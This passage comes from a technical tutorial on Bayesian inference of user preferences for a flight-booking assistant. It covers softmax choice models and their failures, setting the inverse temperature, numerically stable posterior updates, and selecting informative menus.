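The Luce rule can also give absurd predictions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a version of a 1960 example by Debreu, in which half of a population prefers red buses to blue ones. Two companies run red buses, and people are evenly split between them. Every pair of buses is then a 50:50 choice, so all three have the same strength and the Luce rule gives each a third of the passengers. Red buses would carry two thirds, although only half of the population prefers red. A sensible prediction is one half for the blue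 bus and one quarter for each red one.

The example is about a population. A tracker avoids part of the problem because it applies the axiom to each candidate separately and then averages the results. With equal priors on A, B and C, it predicts a 50:50 split between F1 and F2. When F3 is added, the averaged probabilities are 0.39 for F1 and 0.24 for F2, or odds of 1.6 to 1. F3, the fast flight, takes more choices from F2 than from F1, as we would expect. But the odds can shift this way only because the tracker is uncertain about the user, so the effect disappears as the posterior concentrates on one candidate.

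### How duplicates mislead the tracker

Airlines often sell the same flight under several flight numbers. Suppose a traveller whose preferences match candidate B sees Menu 1 three times and chooses F1, F2 and F3 once each. These choices are 5.1 times as probable under B as under C.

Now suppose F1 appears under two flight numbers. The traveller ignores the numbers and chooses as before, but the softmax gives each listing its own strength, so the same choices are now only 2.5 times as probable under B as under C. With four listings the ratio is 0.93, which slightly favours C, the candidate that cares mostly about speed. After thirty choices in the same proportions, C would be about twice as probable as B if the two started with equal probability.

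The error arises because under B each listing of F1 should attract as many choices as F3. So a traveller who chooses the four listings a third of the time, instead of the expected two thirds, seems to be avoiding cheap flights. Under C, few people would choose those listings anyway, so their number hardly matters.

An assistant can merge identical flights before it computes the likelihood. Two similar flights that leave ten minutes apart are harder to handle, because the builder has to decide whether travellers see them as one option or two.

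### Similarity, attraction and compromise

The buses and the flight numbers are examples of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its choices from the options it resembles. Luce knew his axiom left out such effects. According to Decision Science News, he meant it as a simple theory with testable consequences, so that its failures would show what to add.

The attraction effect is harder to reconcile with the axiom. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues describe a hypothetical choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, in which 70 percent of people choose Paris. Adding a third trip, to London without coffee, raises the share who choose London with coffee from 30 to 40 percent, even though the new trip is plainly worse than the other London trip. No random utility model with fixed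 utilities can produce this increase, because adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be the best. On a booking site, a flight as fast as F3 but more expensive could make F3 look more attractive, and the tracker would count the extra choices of F3 as evidence of a preference for speed.

In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes, as F2 does on Menu 1. If a price-minded traveller chooses F2 because it seems safe, the posterior shifts towards B, the candidate under which F2 is most probable.

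### Smaller menus and more flexible models

The simplest remedy is to show two flights at a time. Independence of irrelevant alternatives places no restriction on a single pair, and no third flight can act as a decoy or a duplicate. However, each choice carries at most one bit of information, compared with at most about 1.6 bits for a menu of three. Pairs also leave the assistant poorly prepared to predict choices from larger menus. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that pairwise choices cannot identify the correlations in a probit model. For example, if all options have the same average utility, every pair splits 50:50 whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three are enough to identify the correlations.

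A nested logit keeps the larger menu but groups similar options into nests. A nest's strength is (Σ exp(βu/λ))^λ, where the sum runs over the options in the nest and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the model is the ordinary softmax, and near 0 a nest of identical options counts as a single option. With λ = 0.2, the four listings of F1 together have the strength of 1.3 flights. The three choices in the example are then 3.9 times as probable under B as under C, much closer to the original 5.1.

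A correlated probit has a similar effect because it lets similar options share part of their noise. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) places both models in a class where the choice between two options depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the options are. In these models, two flights that differ only slightly in price can be easier to compare than two that differ in everything, even if the gap in utility is the same, whereas the softmax gives both pairs the same choice probabilities.

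He and Natenzon also showed that the class's only testable implication is moderate transitivity. If a user usually chooses x over y and y over z, the probability that they choose x over z must be at least the smaller of those two probabilities. The Luce rule is stricter and requires it to be at least the larger. Nested logits and correlated probits are random utility models, so neither can explain the attraction effect.

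### A model of bounded cognition

De Peuter and colleagues started from a psychological model by Howes and others in which people have stable preferences but see them imperfectly. The user has a noisy estimate of each option's utility and noisy comparisons of the options on each feature (higher, lower or about equal). The user combines the two and picks the option with the highest expected utility. If someone is unsure how good the London trip is, seeing that it beats another trip is useful information, so the attraction effect can come from a sensible use of limited evidence.

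The likelihood in this model has no tractable formula, because it averages over everything the user might have perceived. De Peuter and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks to approximate it, and named the result the computationally rational choice surrogate (CRCS). One network predicts the expected utilities from the noisy observations, and the other predicts the choice probabilities from the menu, the weights and the noise settings. An extended version, LC-CRCS, also lets the average features of the menu shift the user's weights, an idea taken from the linear context logit, which is a softmax with menu-dependent weights.

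The table compares the models on four sets of human choices. It gives each model's total negative log-likelihood on choices held out from fitting, and lower is better.

| Choices | Softmax | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Compactness of voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
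| Value of rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best model in each row improves on the softmax by about 2 to 6 percent. That range may overstate the benefit for an ordinary booking site, because the researchers who collected the hotel and property data designed the menus to produce context effects. On the car data, the linear context logit did best, which De Peuter and colleagues attribute to having too few menus to train their networks.

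On the voting-district data, CRCS predicted held-out choices only 2 percent better than the softmax, but the ranking implied by its inferred utilities was much closer to the rankings people had given separately. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.162 for the softmax, 0.622 for CRCS and 0.525 for LC-CRCS. A small gain in prediction can therefore accompany a large change in the estimated preferences. All the district choices were between two options, which suggests that pairwise menus do not remove every problem with the softmax.

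This comparison used only six sets of districts, and the result depended on the priors De Peuter and colleagues placed on the noise settings. They say that penalties like these priors were essential for getting consistent utilities from the context-sensitive models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from well-chosen priors as well as a better account of how people choose.

CRCS also did well with little data. In a simulated interview using recorded answers from 75 participants in the property study, each model selected 25 questions per person. Both versions of CRCS predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the other models at every step after the start.

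A tracker could use CRCS as its likelihood and keep the same candidate set and Bayes' rule, with the noise settings either fixed or added to each candidate. But the network works only for menus of the size it was trained on, and it needs many realistic menus for training. A booking assistant that shows three flights on one route and eight on another would need a separate network for each size.

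## Setting the inverse temperature

The softmax likelihoods for Menu 1 used β = 5 without a reason for that value. Under one candidate, the denominators of the softmax cancel when we compare two options x and y:

ln P(x | θ, M) − ln P(y | θ, M) = β (θ·φ(x) − θ·φ(y))

The log-odds of choosing one option over another are β times the gap in their utilities. Under candidate A, F1's utility is 0.32 higher than F2's, so a user with these weights chooses F1 over F2 at odds of 1.4 to 1 if β = 1, 5 to 1 if β = 5 and about 600 to 1 if β = 20. With a high β, every choice therefore counts as strong evidence, even if it was a mistake.

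### How much one choice counts

The table gives the posterior for A, B and C after a single choice from Menu 1, starting from equal priors.

| β | A after F1 | B after F1 | C after F1 | A after F2 | B after F2 | C after F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.431 | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.322 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.285 | 0.038 | 0.224 | 0.467 | 0.310 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.971 | 0.024 |
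| Infinity | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the user chooses F1, the log odds of A over C are 0.59 at β = 1, 2.88 at β = 5 and 11.2 at β = 20. They grow almost in proportion to β, so one choice at β = 5 separates A from C about as well as five choices at β = 1. But the odds of A over B never exceed 3 to 1 after one choice, because F1 has probability one third under B at any β.

The F2 columns show the drawback of a high β. If a price-minded traveller clicks on F2 by mistake, A keeps 22 percent of the probability at β = 5 but only half a percent at β = 20. A likelihood floor can limit this damage, but a sensible β already prevents much of it.

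### Choices identify only β × θ

For any positive number c, a user with weights θ and inverse temperature β chooses each option from any menu with the same probability as a user with weights cθ and inverse temperature β/c. The probabilities match because both users have the same softmax exponent, (β/c)(cθ)·φ(o) = βθ·φ(o). Therefore, no amount of choice data is enough to distinguish them.

The log odds of choosing x over y equal (βθ)·(φ(x) − φ(y)), which is a linear equation in the unknown vector βθ. With d features, βθ can therefore be recovered uniquely if the menus provide d linearly independent feature differences.

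Menu 1 does not provide enough independent equations to determine both β and the weights. F1 and F2 differ by (0.4, −0.4), and F2 and F3 by (0.3, −0.3), so both equations contain only β times the difference between the two weights. On this menu, candidate A at β = 5 makes the same predictions as the vector (0.6, 0.4) at β = 20, since 5 × 0.8 = 20 × 0.2. To tell whether a user has a strong preference but chooses noisily, or a mild preference but chooses consistently, the assistant needs flights that do not all trade cheapness for speed at the same rate.

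A value of β is meaningful only once the builder has fixed the feature scales and the length of the preference vectors. If cheapness and speed ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the user with β = 5 would have β = 0.05. If the builder rescaled A to a Euclidean length of 1, A would become (0.994, 0.110), and the same user would have β = 4.53. Copying a β from another project therefore makes sense only if both projects use the same feature scales and vector length.

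When Stanley and colleagues estimated utility functions from people's choices, many sets of weights that differed only by a constant multiplier fitted equally well, and their optimiser often stopped before it reached a stable solution. They added a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each weight, which fixes the scale but pulls the estimates slightly towards zero.

### Calibration on known preferences

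The most direct way to measure β is to tell people what to prefer and see how well they choose. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave each person a known reward function and estimated β as the value that made the person's responses most probable. A booking assistant could ask travellers to choose flights for a colleague who would pay about 9 euros to save an hour, as in candidate A.

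At the best β, the model's expected utility equals the average utility of the options people chose, because this is where the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero. Suppose a traveller choosing for this colleague sees Menu 1 ten times and takes F1 seven times, F2 twice and F3 once. The average utility of these choices is 0.71, so the best β is about 3.6, where the softmax's expected utility is also 0.71.

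Ten choices give a poor estimate of β, with a standard error of about 1.7. Reducing the error to 0.5 would take about 110 choices from this menu. If the traveller chose F1 all ten times, the best-fitting β would be infinite, so a builder with few calibration choices should put a prior on β as well.

The same condition helps when there are no calibration data. Jeon and colleagues derive the softmax as the maximum-entropy choice distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average. A larger shortfall means a lower β. For a user with candidate A on Menu 1, the average shortfall is 0.24 at β = 1, 0.08 at β = 5 and 0.0005 at β = 20. If the cheapness scale covers 400 euros, these shortfalls are worth about 107 euros, 35 euros and 24 cents. A builder may not know what β to expect from travellers, but can probably rule out an average shortfall of 107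 euros or 24 cents.

Calibration assumes people are as careful with an assigned preference as with their own. A traveller may pay less attention when choosing for an imaginary colleague, or more because someone is testing them. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β without assigning people a preference.

### Maximum likelihood over many users

A service with records of earlier users can fit β without knowing what any of them wanted. For each value of β, it computes the probability of each user's choices under every candidate, averages over the candidates using the prior, and multiplies the results across users:

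L(β) = Πᵤ Σₖ P(θₖ) Πₜ P(oᵤₜ | θₖ, β, Mᵤₜ)

Here u runs over users, k over candidates and t over rounds. Since β is a single number, the builder can try a few dozen values and keep the one with the highest L.

A fitted β is only as informative as the rest of the model. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted β to thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players click through links from one Wikipedia article to a given target. The targets were known, so this was calibration. The best-fitting model had β = 0.4 and assumed that players could navigate reliably to about 150 familiar articles, such as "United States", and use them as stepping stones. Without the stepping stones, the fit was about twice as bad in log-likelihood, and changing β made almost no difference. A low fitted β is therefore also a reason to suspect missing candidates.

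Users differ in how carefully they choose, so one β for everyone may be too crude. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimated a level of attentiveness for each user of a language model who compares pairs of answers. In their model, a user with attentiveness η prefers the answer from model A with probability

1/2 + η (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the probability for a fully attentive user. At η = 0 the user tosses a coin. Cai and Li fit the distribution of η over all users with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating each user's η and improving the distribution. They then keep only the labels from attentive users.

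Lower attentiveness moves easy and hard decisions towards chance by the same factor, while a lower β affects close decisions most. But attentiveness has the same identification problem as β. The user picks model A 60 percent of the time both when μ = 0.6 and η = 1 and when μ = 1 and η = 0.2. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that μ is known, since experts can estimate it from a few tens of labelled samples. Their main analysis gives every user the same μ. A preference tracker cannot make that assumption, because a user with unusual tastes would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users where the assumption fails.

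### A joint grid over θ and β

The tracker can also learn β and the preferences together. It gives a probability to every pair (θ, β), updates all the pairs with Bayes' rule, and sums over β to get the posterior for each candidate. With 544 directions and six values of β there are 3,264 pairs, which still takes very little computation. The values of β should be spaced by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, because the difference between 1 and 2 matters more than that between 19 and 20. The candidate vectors θ should all have the same length, or the grid will contain the same product βθ several times.

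The three candidates and β values of 1, 5 and 20 form nine pairs, each with a prior of 1/9. The user chooses F1 from Menu 1, then F3 when the same menu appears again. For each pair, the tracker multiplies the likelihoods of the two choices. For A at β = 5, this gives 0.792 × 0.048 = 0.038. Because the priors are equal, dividing each product by the sum of all nine, 0.615, gives the joint posterior.

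| | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | Sum over β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1759 | 0.0620 | 0.0000 | 0.2379 |
| B | 0.1806 | 0.1806 | 0.1806 | 0.5418 |
| C | 0.1670 | 0.0533 | 0.0000 | 0.2203 |
| Sum over candidates | 0.5235 | 0.2959 | 0.1806 | 1 |

The two choices could come from a user who values price and speed equally, or from one who strongly prefers one of them and chooses carelessly. With β fixed at 20, the tracker would give B, the balanced candidate, a probability of 0.9998. With β fixed at 1, it would hardly distinguish between the candidates. The joint grid weights each β by how well it has predicted the choices, and gives B a probability of 0.54.

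A few choices from one person rarely determine β, so the prior on β matters. The distribution of β among earlier users is a good source for that prior.

Noisy choices contain less information about preferences, so inferences from them are less accurate even when β is estimated correctly. Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairings of 24 rounds each. The correlation between a player's true and inferred altruism was 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent third of players and 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest third.

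### Why overestimating β is usually worse

The common advice to guess β low comes from Ghosal and colleagues. They noted that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. They tested whether this mattered on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, where a simulated person's reward depended on the colours. The preference vector had four weights and a length of 1, and the candidate set had 1,000 such vectors, so their inference was exact in the same sense as the tracker's.

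The simulated person gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, which were paths across the grid; comparisons, which were choices between two paths; and emergency stops, which were choices of when to halt a moving robot. To fit β, Ghosal and colleagues used five responses to each of four known reward functions. They then collected five responses to an unknown one and measured regret, scaled so that 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than a random policy.

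For all three kinds of feedback, the fitted β did about as well as the true β. The default of 1 did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than β = 1 implies. When the person was more reliable than that, the default barely increased regret but made the estimated weights less accurate, which matters to a builder who wants to know a user's preferences as well as recommend a good flight.

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry. The first is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true preference maximises the likelihood whatever β the model assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and Menu 1 provides a counterexample in which a low β favours the wrong preference. A user with the vector (0.6, 0.4) who never errs always takes F1. At β = 5 the likelihood of that choice is 0.46 under the true vector and 0.79 under A, so after ten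 such choices A is about 220 times as probable as the truth. Only choices from other menus can correct the error.

Their second proposition is that the posterior becomes more confident as β rises. The argument covers only β = 0 and the limit at infinity, and confidence can fall as β rises between them. If the only candidates are A and (0.6, 0.4), then after one choice of F1 the probability of A is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.63 at β = 5, 0.56 at β = 20 and 0.5 again in the limit, where both candidates give F1 probability 1.

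The third proposition does most of the work, and its bound holds. If the person makes a suboptimal choice o, and the best option is better by a gap of Δ under the true preference θ*, then

P(o | θ*, β, M) ≤ exp(−βΔ)

because the denominator of the softmax is at least as large as the strength of the best option. Each slip can therefore reduce the true candidate's likelihood exponentially in β.

In the flight example, suppose a user whose preferences match candidate A and whose true β is 5 makes 20 choices from Menu 1 in typical proportions, taking F1 16 times, F2 three times and F3 once. The tracker compares A with B, starting from equal priors.

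| β assumed by the tracker | Odds between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 to 1 for A |
| 5 | 16,000 to 1 for A |
| 20 | 4,700 to 1 for B |

Underestimating β slows learning, but overestimating it leads the tracker to the wrong candidate, and more choices in these proportions only make the tracker more certain of that candidate. The joint grid works well here, putting 99.7 percent of the probability on A with β = 5.

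β also affects which question is worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, but comparisons were more informative from noisy ones, even with the same β for both. A noisy person who can choose any path will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can be limited to two revealing options. An assistant that selects its menus to learn from them may therefore choose badly if its β is wrong.

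In their test with people, seven participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, with six steps per second and a marker that kept sliding if the participant did nothing. Compared with the default, the fitted β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the system chose which feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It did not significantly reduce regret for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The direction agrees with the simulations, but seven people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

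### Carelessness and systematic bias

A lower β can represent carelessness, since both bring the choice probabilities closer together, but a systematic bias can change their order. With β above zero, a softmax always gives the option with higher utility a higher probability, so it can't describe a user whose bias makes them choose the worse flight most of the time. If the true weights are held fixed, the best fit for such a user is β = 0, at which the choices have no effect on the inferred preferences.

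Ghosal and colleagues tested how well fitting β could compensate for weaker biases. For demonstrations, it helped when the simulated person gave too little weight to later rewards (myopia) or paid attention mainly to the most intense moments. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting didn't help when the person was too optimistic about what would happen, because the best β varied so much between reward functions that a value from calibration did not carry over to the next task. For emergency stops, fitting β made little difference even when the person was myopic.

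Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a much stronger bias. They trained a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, on pairs of answers to questions that often mislead people. Each pair had a correct answer and one that reflected a known bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The labels were simulated, and three out of four marked the biased answer as better.

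A fixed β cannot correct such labels. If Δ is the score advantage of the biased answer, the best fit to a 3:1 split has βΔ = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller β makes Δ larger but never negative, because the labels determine only the product βΔ. Consistent with this, the language model's accuracy on the larger of two datasets fell from 42.4 percent before training to about 1.7 percent after it, whether β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 or drawn at random for each question.

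Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimated the probability D that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and on the larger dataset they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 (0.4 − D)))

The formula gives a β of 0.95 at D = 0.3 but only 0.05 at D = 0.5, so it works almost like a filter. Accuracy rose to 67.6 percent. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, accuracy reached 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for fixed and random values of β.

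The labels alone point to the wrong answer, so the improvement must come from the judge, and the results by type of bias support this. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types on which the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples per type to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong.

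A more basic problem for a preference tracker is that this method's β depends on which option the person chose, so the probabilities of the options no longer add up to 1. For example, if the gap is 1 in favour of x, and β is 1 when the person picks x and 0.05 when they pick y, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.49. The tracker can use these numbers to discount evidence, but not as probabilities of a choice. The method also favours whatever the judge considers reasonable. The test questions had correct answers, but a traveller who pays 300 euros to save an hour may simply prefer to do so. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

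A β that depends only on circumstances known before the choice avoids this problem. Jeon and colleagues' general formula allows a separate β for each observation, and the likelihoods still multiply. For example, a builder could use calibration data to set β = 5 for bookings on a computer and β = 1 for hurried ones on a phone. If a user takes F1 on a computer and later F3 on a phone, the posterior is 0.60 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.06 for C. With β = 5 for both choices, it would be 0.21, 0.61 and 0.18.

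In Horter and colleagues' experiment, a β based only on whether the question invited bias did no better than a fixed one (9.4 percent correct on the smaller dataset). Such a β can adjust how much weight a choice gets, but it can't capture the direction of the bias. To capture the direction, the choice model needs a term for the bias itself, such as a bonus for the flight at the top of the list.

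## Updating the posterior and recommending from it

Once the tracker has a candidate set, a choice model and a value of β, it can process a user's choices. The formula for the posterior multiplies probabilities, but a program should add their logarithms, because a long product of small numbers eventually becomes too small for a computer to store.

### The update, step by step

For every candidate θₖ the tracker stores a log-weight wₖ, which starts as the logarithm of the prior. After each choice it does the following:

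1. Score every option on the menu under every candidate: sₖ(o) = β θₖ·φ(o).
2. Compute the logarithm of each candidate's softmax denominator. If mₖ is the candidate's highest score on this menu, this is Lₖ = mₖ + ln Σ exp(sₖ(o) − mₖ), summed over the options. Programmers call the operation log-sum-exp.
3. Subtract Lₖ from the score of the chosen option. The result is the log-likelihood.
4. Add the log-likelihood to wₖ.
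5. Find the largest log-weight and subtract it from all of them.
6. Take the exponential of each log-weight and divide by the total. This gives the posterior. The log-weights themselves carry over to the next round.

Suppose the user takes F1 from Menu 1 and β is 5. Under A the three scores are 4.15, 2.55 and 1.35. Subtracting 4.15 leaves 0, −1.6 and −2.8, whose exponentials add up to 1.263. The logarithm of 1.263 is 0.233, so L is 4.383 and the log-likelihood of F1 is −0.233. The same steps give −1.099 for B and −3.109 for C. The priors are equal, so we can leave them out. Step 5 then gives log-weights of 0, −0.865 and −2.876, and step 6 gives a posterior of 0.677 for A, 0.285 for B and 0.038 for C.

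### Underflow and overflow

The smallest positive number in double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Anything much smaller becomes zero, which is called underflow. If a user took F1 from Menu 1 every time, a tracker that multiplied the likelihoods would give C a weight of exactly zero after 240 choices, and no later choice could raise it above zero. This would happen after 34 choices in single precision and after 6 in half precision. Normalising after every round postpones the problem by only about 20 choices in double precision. The logarithm of C's weight after 240 choices is about −746, which a computer can store easily.

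The softmax can also fail in the other direction, because the exponential of a large score may exceed the largest number the format can hold. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, put the limit at a score of 710 in double precision and 11 in half precision. At β = 20, F1 has a score of 16.6 under A, which is too high for half precision. A builder who forgot to rescale prices could exceed the double-precision limit with an 800-euro fare.

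Subtracting the highest score first prevents both failures. The largest exponential is then exp(0) = 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at least 1, so an exponential that underflows changes it negligibly. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the subtraction loses essentially no accuracy. They also found that a shortcut for step 6, which subtracts the log of the total inside the exponential instead of dividing, tends to produce larger rounding errors. With a few hundred candidates in double precision, the difference is too small to matter.

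A hard likelihood also works in this form, because a likelihood of 0 becomes a log-likelihood of minus infinity. But if the user's choices rule out every candidate, step 5 subtracts minus infinity from itself, which is undefined. The program should check for this case and report that no candidate fits the data.

### A second choice

In the next round the assistant shows Menu 2, with two flights. G1 = (0.8, 0.5) is cheaper and G2 = (0.4, 0.8) is faster. The user takes G1.

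| | After F1 | Likelihood of G1 | Product | After F1 and G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| B | 0.285 | 0.562 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| C | 0.038 | 0.240 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

The second choice changes the posterior less than the first did. G1 is 3.5 times as probable under A as under C, whereas F1 was about 18 times as probable.

Reversing the two rounds gives the same final posterior. After G1 alone the posterior is 0.511, 0.342 and 0.147. Multiplying by the likelihoods of F1 and normalising again gives 0.770, 0.217 and 0.012. The order doesn't matter because the final log-weight is the sum of the log-prior and one log-likelihood per choice. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) likewise writes the posterior as the prior times the product of all the response likelihoods.

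The result depends on the two assumptions from Arcanjo and colleagues, fixed preferences and independent choices. The section on the likelihood floor covers preferences that change. Habit often breaks the independence assumption. A traveller who takes F1 on Monday may take it again on Tuesday without looking at the alternatives. The second choice then contains no new information, but the tracker still squares the odds of A over C, raising them from 18 to 1 to about 315 to 1.

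A builder can use order invariance to test the code by shuffling the choices and checking that the posterior stays the same to within rounding error. The test is also useful for systems that are only meant to behave like the tracker. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined a language model that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate their Bayesian tracker. On the original interactions, the model's recommendations matched the tracker's 84 percent of the time. Shuffling the first four rounds did not change this rate significantly. This result is weaker than order invariance, because many individual recommendations could change while the overall rate stayed the same.

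### Recommending from the posterior mean

The natural recommendation is the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates. Utility is linear in the weights, so the average simplifies:

Σₖ P(θₖ) θₖ·φ(o) = (Σₖ P(θₖ) θₖ)·φ(o) = θ̄·φ(o)

Here θ̄ is the posterior mean, the average of the candidate vectors weighted by their probabilities. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) use this identity in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, and Qiu and colleagues recommend flights in the same way. With 624 candidates and four features, the assistant needs only the four numbers in θ̄ to rank any list of flights. The identity holds even if the tracker's beliefs about different weights are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

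After F1 and G1, the posterior mean is about (0.80, 0.20). Suppose the assistant must recommend one of two flights, H1 = (0.9, 0.2) and H2 = (0.8, 0.8).

| | A | B | C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| H2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An assistant that acted on the most probable candidate, A, would recommend H1. For the user, H1 is better than H2 by 0.03 if A is right but worse by 0.25 if B is right, and B still has a probability of 22 percent. H2 therefore has the higher posterior mean.

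Averaging the vectors assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same under every candidate, so the result depends on how the builder scaled them. On the scales used earlier (400 euros and five hours), the mean (0.80, 0.20) implies paying about 20 euros to save an hour. Converting each candidate to euros per hour before averaging gives 33 euros instead. More than a quarter of that comes from C, which has a probability of only 1.2 percent but implies paying 720 euros an hour. Choice data cannot determine which average is right, so the builder has to decide whether to count a large loss in euros for an unlikely type of user at its full value.

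A different goal can also change the recommendation. Qiu and colleagues score an assistant by how often its recommendation matches the user's choice. Under the posterior above, H1 has a 0.77 probability of matching the choice of a user who never makes mistakes, although H2 has the higher expected utility. A tracker that recommends the option the user is most likely to choose could therefore score slightly higher than one that uses the posterior mean.

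Predicting a choice correctly requires averaging the candidates' choice probabilities. With equal probabilities on A, B and C, this gives 0.39, 0.24 and 0.37 for the three flights on Menu 1. The mean alone is not enough, because here it is (0.5, 0.5), which gives each flight a probability of one third.

### How fast the tracker learns

Suppose the user's true preference vector is θ*. One choice o changes the log-odds of θ* over another candidate θₖ by ln P(o | θ*, M) − ln P(o | θₖ, M). The user makes each choice with probability P(o | θ*, M), so the average change is

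D = Σ P(o | θ*, M) ln [P(o | θ*, M) / P(o | θₖ, M)], summed over the options o in M

D is the KL divergence between the two candidates' predictions. It is never negative, and is zero only if both candidates predict the same probabilities. The log-odds therefore move towards the true candidate by D per choice on average. Starting from equal odds, the tracker needs about ln(R)/D choices to reach odds of R to 1.

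On Menu 1 at β = 5, a choice of F3 adds 0.79 to the log-odds of C over B, F2 subtracts 0.41 and F1 subtracts 2.01. A user whose true vector is C makes these choices with probabilities 0.734, 0.221 and 0.045, so the average gain is 0.40 nats (natural-log units) per choice. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so reaching them takes about 12 choices. For C over A, the average gain is 1.94 nats and 3 choices are enough.

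The odds typically take 12 choices to reach 99 to 1, but the number varies a lot between users. After 12 choices, the odds have reached 99 to 1 for about 58 percent of users with vector C, and after about 24 choices they have done so for 90 percent. One untypical choice of F1 cancels the evidence from about two and a half choices of F3.

The number of choices needed also depends strongly on β. For C against B, it is 183 at β = 1, 12 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 20. Raising β from 1 to 5 speeds up learning by a factor of about 16, because each choice is stronger evidence and the user makes fewer misleading choices. These figures assume that the tracker uses the user's true β.

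Similar candidates take the most choices to tell apart. On the grid with steps of one tenth, C's nearest neighbour with a weight on cheapness above 0.1 is (0.2, 0.8). Each choice from menu 1 gives on average only 0.018 nats of evidence against it, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take about 250 choices. Few travellers will make that many, but confusing the two vectors does little harm because they lead to nearly the same recommendations. If the true preference is missing from the set, the posterior moves towards the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from it, as the section on coverage discusses.

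### Informative menus

The tracker can estimate how much a menu will teach it before showing it. The usual measure is the expected information gain:

EIG(M) = Σₖ P(θₖ) Σₒ P(o | θₖ, M) ln [P(o | θₖ, M) / P(o | M)]

P(o | M) is the tracker's prediction, averaged over the candidates. The inner sum is again a KL divergence, here between one candidate's prediction and the average. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* gives an equivalent form, the uncertainty about the choice minus the uncertainty that would remain if the preferences were known. A menu is most informative when the candidates make confident but conflicting predictions about the choice.

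The table gives the gain in nats at β = 5 and the number of choices needed to reach odds of 99 to 1 for C over B when C is true.

| Menu | Gain before any choice | Gain after F1 | Choices for C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 12 |
| Menu 2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 22 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 8 |
| Three identical flights | 0 | 0 | Never |

Two extreme flights give the most information here, but an airline may not sell them. A menu whose flights differ only in price is much less useful. Offering (0.9, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.5) gains only 0.05 nats, because all three candidates favour the cheaper flight. A pair that differs in only one feature is most useful when the builder does not know whether users like or dislike that feature, as with the positive and negative weights in Qiu and colleagues' candidate set.

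Qiu and colleagues tested how much the menus matter. They drew 5,000 random menus of flights and selected among them by how much the user's choice would raise the log-probability of the true preference. After five rounds with highly informative menus, their tracker was almost perfect. Selecting menus this way requires knowing the true preference, which is possible only in a simulation, so a real assistant has to use the expected gain instead.

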